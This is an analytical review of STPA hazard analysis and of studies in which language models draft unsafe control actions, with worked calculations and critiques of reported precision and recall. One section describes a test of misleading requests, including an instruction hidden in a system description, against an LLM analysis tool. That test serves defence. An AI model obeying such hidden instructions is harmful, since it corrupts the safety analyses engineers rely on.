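Completeness in this limited sense is still useful because a program can check every order in which ten events might occur, while four people in a workshop can't guarantee that they have considered them all. Reviewers can then focus on whether the model, the property and the permitted departures are right. This is easier than looking for contexts missing from a table, because the assumptions are written down in one place.

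Formal models take work to build. A company that already designs its systems in SysML can reuse much of that material, while others would have to create a model for the hazard analysis. Thomas argued in 2013 that complete behavioural models rarely exist early in a project and that models of physical parts only approximate reality, so his method leaves the decision about each hazard to engineers. A sensible compromise is to start with a context table and build a formal model later for the commands whose timing and order matter most.

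### Controllers without a specification

A departure from expected behaviour can be defined only if someone has described the expected behaviour. Engineers can describe the autobrake's expected behaviour in a few rules. A pedestrian-braking controller that learned from examples has no such rules, and translating its weights into TLA+ wouldn't produce a model that anyone could usefully analyse.

Engineers can write down what the controller is supposed to do and look for dangerous departures from that. They can also leave the controller out and model only the plant, meaning the controlled process. Asare and colleagues take this second approach. Their framework contains only states and the commands that change them, and they found that they didn't need to model a controller to identify hazardous commands.

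An analyst can use a plant model to calculate when not braking is unsafe. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and can slow by 7 metres per second every second. It needs 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between decisions. When a stationary pedestrian is 30 metres away, the controller can go one decision without braking and the car can still stop in time. When the pedestrian is 15 metres away, not braking is unsafe because the car will be only 13.6 metres away at the next decision, which is less than its stopping distance.

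The UCA is therefore "the controller does not brake when a pedestrian in the path is less than 15.4 metres away". The calculation assumes a dry road and brakes that act at once, but nothing about how the controller works. It also shows why a plant model needs a careful definition of "leads to a hazard". If the controller could do anything afterwards, even not braking at 100 metres might end in a collision. It is more useful to say that not braking leads to a hazard only when no later command could prevent the collision.

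For street driving, however, the model of the plant must include pedestrians, other vehicles, the weather and the road as well as the car. The analysis can't find the UCA about stopping on a railway crossing unless the model includes a railway. Formal analysis therefore suits an aircraft's brakes better than city traffic, and this would be true even if the controller were conventional software instead of a learned one.

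A plant model also can't show which UCAs a particular controller is likely to commit. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained through reinforcement learning, argues that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained controllers. This argument is more convincing for the causes of UCAs than for the UCAs themselves, since the 15.4-metre limit is the same for any controller.

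Thomas's method for adding sensor details is harder to apply to a learned controller. Engineers can write a table that relates three speed sensors to "the train is moving", but not one that relates millions of pixels to "a pedestrian is in the path". The broad context table remains valid, but engineers have to establish its link to the sensor readings through testing. The table's requirements help with this, because testers can check the controller's commands against them without understanding its weights.

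For an AI coding agent, some of the variables are hard to define. For example, the safety of a command to delete files might depend on whether a backup exists, whether the engineer has cancelled the task, and whether the files are within the scope of the task. These three variables give a table of only eight contexts and 16 judgements. A program can check for a backup or a cancelled task, but it can't judge the scope if the engineer has only asked the agent to "clean up the project".

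## Generating unsafe control actions with language models

Context tables and formal models still depend on engineers' knowledge of the system. A program can list every combination of flight phase and speed, but someone has to know that wheels still spinning after takeoff can damage the aircraft. Because a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, it may be able to suggest such facts without anyone first building them into a model of the system. It may also suggest false claims that are worded as fluently as the true ones.

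Researchers have used language models in STPA in four main ways, which differ in how much structure they put around the model. For each way, the table gives an invented example of what researchers might ask the model about the autobrake.

| Design | Request to the language model |
|---|---|
| Direct questioning | Could the autobrake giving the brake command too late lead to insufficient deceleration? |
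| Drafting inside an STPA tool | Here are the control structure, the losses and the hazards. Write 50 UCAs. |
| Extraction with repeated queries | List every sensor in this design document. (The program asks several times in different ways.) |
| Fixed cells | Fill in this cell: autobrake, brake command, wrong timing or order. If it cannot apply, explain why. |

### Direct questions to a chatbot

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on hazard analysis of a water heater. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3 at the time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the simplest version of the heater, a controller switches on a heating element in a tank and a thermometer reports the water temperature. More complex versions added inflow and outflow valves and a second feedback loop.

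They gave ChatGPT a short description of each version, covering its components, the signals between them, some assumptions and the hazards. One hazard was water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They called it a "dangerous event", in case ChatGPT had learned other meanings of "hazard". They also wrote that there were no other dangerous events, because ChatGPT otherwise added its own, such as the water freezing.

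For each command and hazard, they then asked yes-or-no questions based on six guide phrases: provided, not provided, too early, too late, stopped too soon and applied too long. For example, they asked whether enabling the heater too early could make the outgoing water exceed 90°C. The two researchers, both experienced with STPA, rated every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

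| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with some useful text | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Moderate | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |
| All | 78 | 50 (64%) | 27% |

In Diemert and Weber's study, about 35% of the language model's words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words more than tripled between the simplest heater and the most complex one. Even the most complex heater was far simpler than an aircraft's brakes. The study used only one system at each level of complexity, so part of the increase could come from the particular components that were added.

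In a typical failure, ChatGPT gave the right answer but explained it wrongly. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outgoing water, it correctly answered no. It then claimed that the valve doesn't affect the water's temperature, although cold water flowing in cools the tank. An analyst who believed this could overlook the danger of keeping the valve closed when the tank is too hot.

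The 64% counts every answer that was at least partly useful, even if the rest of it was wrong, and 46 of the 78 answers contained something incorrect. Diemert and Weber didn't report how many of the yes-or-no verdicts were right. Even a correct "yes" isn't a complete UCA, because the question includes a command, a guide phrase and a hazard but no context. The analyst has to find the context in ChatGPT's explanation or work it out alone.

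In that study, people had already chosen the hazards and the questions. Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carry out STPA on their own. They also tested the chatbots on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in a system's activities can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and closer to the requested format. But both chatbots failed to apply systems thinking, and neither followed up on its answers to earlier prompts.

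That second weakness breaks the links between STPA's steps. Suppose a chatbot lists insufficient deceleration as a hazard but later links its UCAs to "brake failure", which isn't on the list. Each UCA might look reasonable, but the team couldn't trace it to a hazard the stakeholders had accepted.

A language model may also produce incorrect hazards. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides on an MIT website about STAMP, includes hazards that ChatGPT produced for a satellite. One was that the onboard processing unit fails to execute commands correctly. This is a component failure, whereas an STPA hazard would be a state of the whole satellite. The output nevertheless included a statement that the hazards followed the STPA guidelines, so a beginner could easily have accepted them.

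### Drafting inside an STPA tool

A tool can compensate for a model's failure to use earlier results by including them in every request. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software library that does this. The library stores each loss, hazard and UCA as a separate record with links to the others. Engineers carry out the first two steps of STPA, and the library then prompts GPT-4o for UCAs.

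The prompt includes the losses and hazards, an image of the control structure, a short definition of a UCA and some examples. It specifies how many UCAs the model should write and requires each to have the five parts of a well-formed UCA. An engineer then reviews the UCAs, deletes the bad ones and adds others. In an earlier study, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) gave GPT-4 one control action at a time, and about half of its outputs were correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues expected a model given the whole diagram to do better.

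They asked GPT-4o for 50 UCAs for a system in the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of them (78%) as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. The caption above these results calls the system an "auto-hold module", but the diagram in the prompt and the sample UCAs are for an aircraft's wheel brakes, so the 78% almost certainly refers to the brakes.

With only 50 UCAs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%, assuming that each UCA is independently right or wrong. That assumption is doubtful, because GPT-4o generated all 50 in one response and the same error could have affected several. The interval also doesn't account for how the result might change with another system.

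GPT-4o may have had an advantage here, because the Handbook is public and could have been in its training data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that most of the UCAs differed from the examples in the request. But the model could still have reproduced UCAs from elsewhere in the Handbook, such as the longer table in its appendix.

The ratings may also have been generous. In one sample UCA, the autobrake gives the brake command during the takeoff roll, but the UCA doesn't specify whether the takeoff is normal or rejected. In another, the brake control unit does not engage the autobrake "when required", which doesn't state the context. GPT-4o also linked this second UCA to aircraft flying too close together, which wheel brakes can't affect. The paper doesn't give the ratings for these two, but both could have passed because it counts a UCA as incorrect only if the model made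 it up or it doesn't concern the system or its environment.

The reviewers' ratings of the loss scenarios give a stronger reason to doubt the 78% figure. The request's list of hazards included some from other examples in the Handbook, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to these unrelated hazards. One was a satellite communication error, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers still rated all 22 as correct and useful. If they judged the UCAs by the same standard, 78% is probably too high.

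Asking for a fixed number of UCAs is also a problem because the number needed depends on the system. The Handbook's appendix lists 37 for the six braking commands, so a model asked for 50 may repeat itself or add trivial entries. For a larger system, 50 would be too few. Asking for 50 also doesn't ensure that the model covers every cell. Four of the five sample UCAs are about the autobrake's brake command, and the paper doesn't report how many cells the 50 covered.

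GPT-4o did better on a narrower task, deciding whether a given hazard should be linked to a given loss. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested 75 pairs from five systems in the Handbook, and the model identified every link that the Handbook makes. It also proposed links that the Handbook doesn't make, including half of those it proposed for a radiation-therapy machine. At least one of these extra links looks right, the one between the unnecessary irradiation of a non-patient and the loss "Physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". These examples may also have been in the model's training data, but checking links one at a time seems a sensible use for it, since an engineer can judge each suggestion quickly.

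### Extraction with repeated queries

Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave engineers to build the control structure, and the engineers may forget a component. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, address this earlier step with EVE (Extraction–Validation–Enumerate), which lists the sensors, controllers and actuators (parts, such as brakes or valves, that act on the physical process) in a technical document. They tested EVE on 100 patents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max.

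EVE first queries the model up to four times for a complete list of components. One query might request the sensors named in the text, while another prompts the model to trace the control loops. EVE combines the answers into one list. It then prompts the model with up to four questions about each candidate, such as whether it belongs on the list and whether it duplicates another entry under a different name, and keeps the candidates that win a vote among the answers. Finally, ordinary code combines the remaining components with types of failure.

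The case for repeating the queries rests on a simple calculation. If one query finds a component with probability *p*, it misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *M* queries are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

With one query, EVE found an average of 65.6% of the components on the correct list (its recall). The table uses this figure as *p* and compares the formula's predictions with the results measured before validation.

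| Queries | Predicted recall | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 16.9% |

The formula works well for two queries but underestimates omissions for three or four. After four queries EVE still missed 7.9% of the components, whereas the formula predicts 1.4%. The likely reason is that some components are hard for every query to find, perhaps because the patent only implies them. If every query missed the same tenth of the components, recall could never exceed 90%. Pooling the work of analysts with the same blind spots has the same limit. Chen and Fleming's results show that omissions soon stop falling exponentially as queries increase, contrary to their claim.

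Extra queries also add many wrong or duplicate entries. Based on the averages, one query on a patent with 20 components would find about 13 of them, along with 10 unwanted entries. Four queries would find about 18, along with 90 unwanted entries. Chen and Fleming attribute much of the lost precision to different names for the same part, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor".

Validation removes most of the unwanted entries, but it also removes some real components. After four rounds of each kind of query, recall was 81.4% and precision 73.8%, which for the same patent means about 16 components and six unwanted entries. Both figures are clearly better than those for a single query. Chen and Fleming cite a peak recall of about 92% next to a precision of 73.8%, but on average no version of EVE achieved both. The 92.1% recall is for a list in which about five out of six entries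 were wrong or duplicates.

All these figures measure how well EVE finds components, not how well it identifies UCAs. Finding components helps with drawing the control structure, but a model could list every part of a braking system and still fail to identify braking during a normal takeoff as dangerous.

The number of UCAs that EVE produces isn't evidence of such judgement either. When the models wrote freely, they gave about four cases per patent, and when code listed the combinations, the average rose to 111. With N_S sensors, N_C controllers and N_A actuators, the number of combinations is:

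4 × (N_A + N_C × N_A + N_S × N_C × N_A)

The 4 stands for four types of failure: not provided when needed, wrongly provided, wrong magnitude and wrong timing. EVE applies these to sensors and actuators as well as controllers, and counts every path by which a failure can reach an actuator. A system with three sensors, one controller and three actuators therefore has 60 combinations of failure type and path. If the controller has one command for each actuator, its ordinary UCA table has only 12 cells.

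Many of the 60 combinations are causes of UCAs rather than UCAs themselves. For example, a late sensor reading that delays the brake command belongs in a loss scenario. The combinations also have no context until the model writes a scenario for each one. Each error in the list of components affects several combinations. In this example, one wrongly listed sensor adds 12 combinations, and one missed actuator removes 20.

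Other researchers automated parts of STPA before EVE, which Chen and Fleming wrongly call the first method for systematically analysing and automating it. Thomas's work and FSTPA-I did so in 2013. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) applied ChatGPT to STPA, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues also generated UCAs with a language model before EVE appeared.

### Fixed cells

A model that lists UCAs freely can skip a cell without anyone noticing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that prevents this by using ordinary code to create every cell. Cody Fleming is an author of both this paper and the one on EVE, so the two aren't independent evidence for adding structure around a model.

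An engineer gives the tool a short description of the system and a list of possible control actions. The tool then works through the analysis in this order:

1. The language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
2. Code creates one cell for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type.
3. The model fills each cell with a UCA or a reason why the type does not apply.
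4. Code creates a space for a safety constraint for each UCA, and the model writes the constraint.
5. Code checks the finished analysis for problems such as missing links and vague words.

If the checks find errors, the engineer can still read the analysis but can't export it as a PDF or email it without recording a reason. The checks automate some of the manual review, such as looking for words like "adequate" that hide a missing condition, but they can't verify whether a UCA is true.

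The model also receives a set of written rules called a "constitution". The full version has 21 rules about the analysis, such as covering all four UCA types and not inventing safety standards. It also has eight rules about running the tool, such as keeping a log of every request, and includes general principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models.

One of the 21 rules requires every constraint to contain a measurable or testable condition, and its example is a warning issued within 200 milliseconds. This avoids vague constraints but could lead the model to make up numbers where the Handbook writes "X". Readers could mistake a made-up limit of 200 milliseconds for one that an engineer had worked out.

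The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency-braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. They report averages of 45 to 183 UCAs per system, but these figures appear to count all cells, including those marked "not applicable". The totals are all multiples of four, and most are higher than the number of constraints, even though the tool creates one constraint for every UCA. The table therefore lists the reported UCAs as cells and the constraints as cells with a UCA. The number of control actions is the number of cells divided by four.

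| Model | Control actions per system | Cells per system | Cells with a UCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 183 | 177 |

Claude Sonnet 4 listed about four times as many control actions as GPT-4o for the same systems. It may have found commands that GPT-4o missed, or it may have split one command into several. The researchers describe such differences as differences in thoroughness, but it isn't possible to tell from the counts alone which explanation is right, and the researchers had no expert analysis to compare the counts with.

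The code therefore guarantees a complete table only for the control actions that the model has listed, and that list can easily change. In another test, the researchers described the same system in 66, 227 and 490 words without adding any components, and the tables had 60, 48 and 80 cells, which correspond to 15, 12 and 20 control actions. An engineer should check the control structure before the tool creates the cells, and its interactive mode allows this.

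The tool also allows only one entry per cell, so it could separately record at most 19 of the 37 UCAs in the Handbook's table for the wheel brakes and four of the 13 for the autobrake's brake command. A model might combine several dangers in one entry, but the resulting constraint would be harder to test. The tool could avoid this limit by prompting the model repeatedly for each cell until it produced no new UCAs.

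### Stability and misleading requests

To measure how much the tool's results vary by chance, the researchers ran four of the five models three times on each system. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero and used a different seed for each of the three runs. A seed is a number that fixes the remaining random choices, although some providers ignore it.

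The standard deviation of the number of cells was at most 12% of the average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, and about 24% for DeepSeek-V3 on the drone. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same number every time.

Two tables with 112 cells can contain different UCAs, so the researchers also searched each analysis for keywords on 29 themes and measured whether the same themes appeared in every run. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.95, while the other three models scored between 0.48 and 0.77. The other models' content therefore varied more than their cell counts suggest. A high score shows that a model's results were repeatable, but not that its UCAs were correct.

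In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the written rules improved a model's answers to misleading requests. They wrote 20 short requests, each of which could lead the model to make a particular mistake, such as citing an invented standard, leaving out a UCA type or obeying an instruction hidden in the system description. The model answered each request three times under each of five versions of the constitution, and the researchers scored the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

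| Rules given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| General principles for Claude | 1.05 |
| 21 rules about the analysis | 1.85 |

The 21 rules also raised the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. Adding the general principles or the eight rules about running the tool made no significant difference. The researchers expected this result for the eight rules because many of them concern logs and settings that a single answer doesn't involve.

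The improvement is large, and the researchers hadn't used these 20 requests to write the rules. But they wrote the rules, the requests and the scoring scheme themselves, so the experiment mostly shows that a model follows specific instructions better than general ones. It doesn't show that the UCAs were more accurate, because an answer could cover all four UCA types, cite no false standards and still omit the case where the car stops on a railway crossing.

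### Cells that are never empty

The researchers also had the tool analyse itself. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these studies, the tool created 156 cells, and the model wrote a UCA in every one. The model also filled all 140 cells when the tool analysed a second AI tool, which reviews code.

Tables made by people usually have some empty cells. The Handbook's table for the wheel brakes has five out of 24, and the one by Carlucci and colleagues for a coding agent has nine out of 28. Some of those gaps may be oversights, but duration cells are often rightly empty. Opus 4.8 had 39 duration cells to fill in its analysis of the tool. One of the tool's control actions is overriding the block on exporting a report. If the engineer does this in an instant, "wrong duration" shouldn't apply.

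The other models left more cells empty when they analysed the same tool. The difference between the number of cells and the number of constraints gives the following results:

| Model | Cells | Cells without a UCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 156 | 0 |

One explanation is that more capable models find real dangers that weaker ones miss. For example, an override might stay in force and let later reports through unchecked, which would be a genuine UCA of wrong duration. The other explanation is over-generation, since a model given a cell to fill will tend to write something even if the cell doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-4o drafted 1,159 hazards for a hiking app. Both explanations could be partly right, but finding a UCA in every one of 296 cells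 makes some over-generation likely.

An empty cell can also mislead readers. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off early, and the tool recorded those cells as "not applicable". The tool's log records the incomplete answers, but someone who reads only the table could mistake a technical fault for a judgement that the command is safe. A separate label, such as "no answer", would prevent this.

Researchers could measure over-generation by including cells that analysts have already agreed should be empty, such as the duration cell for switching off the brake control unit. If a model invented UCAs for most of these, a full table would be weak evidence of how many dangers the system has. Its other entries would be more credible if it left these cells empty and explained why.

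## Testing a tool against expert analyses

Researchers need expert judgement to find out whether a tool's UCAs describe real dangers. They can compare the output with a finished analysis of the same system, write questions whose answers experts have already agreed on, or have experts rate the output.

### What each kind of test can measure

Expert rating takes the least preparation. Specialists read the tool's UCAs and mark each one valid or invalid, and the share marked valid is the tool's precision. The 78% that Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported for GPT-4o is this kind of precision. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach for a portable water production system. HAZOP is an older method in which a team applies guide words such as "more" and "less" to each part of a process.

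Rating a tool's output can't measure its recall, because the raters see only the UCAs the tool proposed. A tool that proposed a single obvious UCA, such as an armed autobrake failing to brake on landing, would have a precision of 100% even if it missed all the others.

Raters also need to know whether they are judging if a danger is real or if the entry is well formed. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* concluded that none of ChatGPT's satellite hazards complied with the Handbook, although the whole Handbook had been uploaded first. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system that overheats the satellite's components. It fails as an STPA hazard, but the satellite's engineers would certainly want to know about it, so one rater could reasonably reject it and another accept it. A separate mark for each question would prevent this kind of disagreement.

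Comparing a tool's output with an expert reference analysis measures both precision and recall. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) used this design for functional safety and compared hazard analyses and safety requirements from language models with those of experienced engineers. The design's weakness is that a valid UCA counts as an error if the experts didn't think of it, which lowers the tool's score for the entries that would be most useful to a team.

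To test models with an answer key, researchers write the questions and set the correct answers in advance. A program can then score thousands of responses in the same way and repeat the test for each new model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* presents LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

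Answer keys are better suited to narrow STPA tasks, such as deciding whether a duration cell should be empty or which hazard a UCA leads to, than to finding UCAs. The hardest part of finding a UCA is thinking of the context, and a question like "In which of these four contexts is the brake command unsafe?" already contains the right one.

### A worked example

Suppose experts have written a reference analysis of an emergency-braking system with 40 UCAs. A tool analyses the same system and proposes 60, of which 30 match the reference. These numbers are invented. The first scores are:

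- precision = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%
- recall = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

A panel of experts then examines the 30 unmatched proposals and accepts 12 as valid UCAs. The panel adds these to the reference, which now has 52.

| | Original reference | After the panel's review |
|---|---|---|
| UCAs the tool proposed | 60 | 60 |
| Valid proposals | 30 | 42 |
| UCAs in the reference | 40 | 52 |
| Precision | 50% | 70% |
| Recall | 75% | 81% |

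The tool's output is the same in both columns. Its precision is 20 points higher in the second because 12 good UCAs were counted as mistakes in the first.

The experts can also be scored against the larger reference. They found 40 of the 52 UCAs, a recall of 77%. This is slightly below the tool's recall, but it is too early to conclude that the tool did better, because the panel added every valid UCA the tool had found and none that a second team of experts might have found. If a second team found ten more UCAs that both the tool and the first team had missed, recall would fall to 42 ÷ 62 = 68% for the tool and 65% for the first team.

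The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many UCAs both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one search finds *a* items, another finds *b*, and *m* items are in both, the total is about:

*a* × *b* ÷ *m*

The estimated total here is 40 × 42 ÷ 30 = 56 UCAs, so about four are missing from both lists. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, the experts and the tool will find the same obvious UCAs and struggle with the same obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

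The panel should also review the original 40 UCAs, since experts make mistakes. If it reviews only the tool's unmatched entries, an incorrect UCA in the reference will count against every tool that rightly leaves it out.

Even careful scoring on one system gives an imprecise result. If each of the 40 UCAs were an independent trial, a measured recall of 75% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. A test of this size couldn't distinguish a tool that finds 70% of UCAs from one that finds 80%.

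### Counts and severity

The number of UCAs a tool produces is a poor measure of its quality, because a tool can raise the number without finding anything new. Suppose the tool in the example splits each of its 30 matching UCAs into three, for adults, children and wheelchair users. It now proposes 120 UCAs, 90 of them valid, so its precision on the original reference rises from 50% to 75%, even though it has found no additional dangers and reviewers have twice as much to read. Testers should merge such duplicates before calculating scores.

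Precision and recall also give every UCA equal weight. Suppose that 10 of the 40 UCAs in the reference could kill someone and the other 30 could only damage the car. Tool A finds all 10 of the deadly ones and 20 of the others. Tool B finds two of the deadly ones and 28 of the others. Both have a recall of 75%, but Tool A is better because Tool B misses eight UCAs that could kill someone.

One remedy is to weight the UCAs by severity. If a deadly UCA counts ten times as much as one that could only damage the car, tool A's recall is 120 ÷ 130 = 92% and tool B's is 48 ÷ 130 = 37%. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so it is better to also report recall separately for each loss. This is easy because STPA links UCAs to hazards and losses.

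False alarms also differ in importance, and a test that records them only as "invalid" doesn't capture the difference. An invalid UCA about the colour of a warning light wastes a few minutes. But wrongly classifying braking during any takeoff as unsafe could lead to a constraint that stops the autobrake from working when the crew rejects a takeoff.

### When two UCAs are the same

All these scores depend on which of the tool's UCAs count as matching the reference. Two analysts rarely word the same UCA the same way, so the matching rule can change a score more than the choice of tool does.

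The simplest rule compares identifiers, such as the name of the controller or the number of the UCA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports that its tool showed 100% disagreement when it compared analyses from different models this way, because the models had used different names for the same controllers.

The researchers replaced this rule with one based on shared words. Their program removes common words such as "the" from each entry, then divides the number of words two entries share by the total number of different words across the two. It pairs the entries with the highest scores, if the score is above 0.4.

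Word overlap can be high between UCAs that differ in meaning and low between UCAs that mean the same thing. The table compares two invented UCAs with "The controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path". The calculation removes "does", "not" and "no" as common words.

| Other UCA | Same danger? | Score | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller brakes when no pedestrian is in the path | No | 0.6 | Yes |
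| Emergency braking fails to activate although a person stands ahead of the car | Yes | 0 | No |

Keeping "not" and "no" in the comparison lowers the first score only to 0.43, which is still a match.

Sentence embeddings handle paraphrase better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model calculates from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The researchers compared the two methods on five pairs of analyses of their own tool, produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For embeddings, they counted two entries as a match if their similarity was at least 0.5.

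| Entries compared | Matched by shared words | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
| UCAs | 22% | 75% |
| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% |

Embeddings matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. For controllers the difference was only three points, probably because controller names are short and leave little room for paraphrase.

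The researchers describe the embedding figures as an upper bound that a good matcher should approach. This holds only if the additional matches are correct, which they didn't have experts check. All the UCAs for one system are about similar things, and embeddings often represent a sentence and its negation similarly. A loose threshold could therefore match "does not brake" with "brakes", which are different UCAs with opposite constraints. The true figure for UCAs probably lies between 22% and 75%, a range too wide to be of much use.

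The match rate is also low when the lists differ greatly in length, because it divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, their tables had 48 and 248 cells. Even if every cell in the shorter table had a match in the longer one, the rate would be only 19%. Precision and recall are easier to interpret because they measure matches against each list separately.

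Having an expert decide whether two UCAs match is slower than the other methods, but it remains the standard for checking them. A program can reduce the expert's work. After an analyst reconciles the names, the program can group UCAs by controller and control action and show the expert only pairs from the same group. It shouldn't also require the pairs to share a UCA type, because the types overlap. The expert then only has to decide whether the contexts describe the same danger.

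The expert needs a rule for matching UCAs that differ in breadth. If the reference has separate UCAs for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and the tool writes one for "a mobile object in the path", the tool could get credit for all three or for only one. Full credit seems fair if the tool's UCA leads to a constraint that covers all three cases. The testers should apply the same rule to human analysts.

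### Why agreement between models is not enough

Several models can make the same mistakes when they analyse the same system, because they are trained on much of the same public text. Their agreement is therefore not a safe substitute for an expert analysis, even though expert time is expensive. If all of them miss the danger of spinning wheels after takeoff, they will all omit this UCA, and comparing their tables won't reveal the omission.

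Agreement between models can be uninformative. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, four models each listed between 7 and 13 losses for an emergency-braking system, and the researchers conclude that the models agree on substance. All four lists include collisions, property damage and breaches of regulations, but these losses would apply to almost any part of a car, so a model could list them without understanding emergency braking.

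Disagreement between models doesn't prove an error either, since one model may have found a real danger that the others missed. Comparing models can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but someone still has to judge the UCAs. The researchers accept this and describe a comparison with human experts as the most important remaining validation.

### ChatGPT against two published analyses

The most direct comparison between a language model and experts on UCAs dates from 2023. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yi Qi and three co-authors used ChatGPT to analyse two systems for which experts had already published an STPA. The systems were automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management, which adjusts customers' power consumption in response to prices or incentive payments so that the grid isn't overloaded.

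They tried three ways of working with ChatGPT:

- *One-off*: the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT carried out the whole analysis.
- *Step by step*: the experts prompted ChatGPT for each step in turn, without questioning its answers.
- *Two-way*: the experts analysed each answer, added their own knowledge and wrote the next question accordingly.

The one-off analysis produced some new UCAs but missed some of those the experts had published. The other two approaches found every published UCA and added more, and the two-way approach added the most. Qi's team concluded that ChatGPT is inadequate without expert intervention but may outperform human experts when people work with it carefully.

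The comparison only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. In the two-way approach, experts contributed their own knowledge at every step, so the result came from both the experts and ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT made the difference, the researchers would have needed a second team of experts to spend the same time on the same systems without it. If the experts already knew the published analyses, they could also have steered ChatGPT towards them.

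The published UCAs for emergency braking were also easy to match. There are only four for the brake command, and one of them is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." It has no context and combines two dangers that analysts should record separately. Almost any statement about the duration of braking would match it. Finding every UCA in a vague reference is therefore a much weaker achievement than finding every one in a precise reference. The UCAs for electricity demand are better. One is that the controller stops demanding extra capacity while an overload remains.

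The step-by-step result is perhaps the more interesting one, because ChatGPT matched all the published UCAs without any expert correcting its answers. For these two systems, dividing the task into steps seems to have been enough to reach full recall. However, recall does not measure how many of the additional UCAs were wrong, and experts would have been most needed to check those.

In two further experiments, the researchers prompted ChatGPT separately for each control action and counted the correct UCAs, meaning those that were accurate, useful and free of irrelevant or illogical content. Two independent teams of experts validated the results.

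The first experiment compared control structures of low, medium and high complexity and found no significant differences. But the low-complexity group had only five control actions, and the experiment was too small to show that complexity doesn't matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between low and high complexity ran from about two fewer correct UCAs per control action to almost three more.

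The second experiment compared three prompts, using 38 control actions from the electricity system. The first was a plain question. The second followed general advice on prompting, such as telling the model to act as a safety expert. The third was specific to STPA. It named the controller, the control action and the controlled component, and requested every UCA type, the context and the link to a hazard.

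| Comparison | Change in correct UCAs per control action | Change in share of UCAs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General advice instead of a plain question | +1.3 (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
| STPA wording instead of a plain question | −0.2 (not significant) | +9 points |
| STPA wording instead of general advice | −1.5 | +6 points |

The STPA wording increased ChatGPT's precision but produced fewer correct UCAs than the general wording. A team that fears missing a danger might therefore prefer the general wording and accept more errors. The loss of 1.5 UCAs is somewhat uncertain because it only just reached statistical significance, and the 38 control actions come from three diagrams of one system, drawn at different levels of detail. The researchers counted correct UCAs without comparing them with a complete list, so this part of the study doesn't measure recall.

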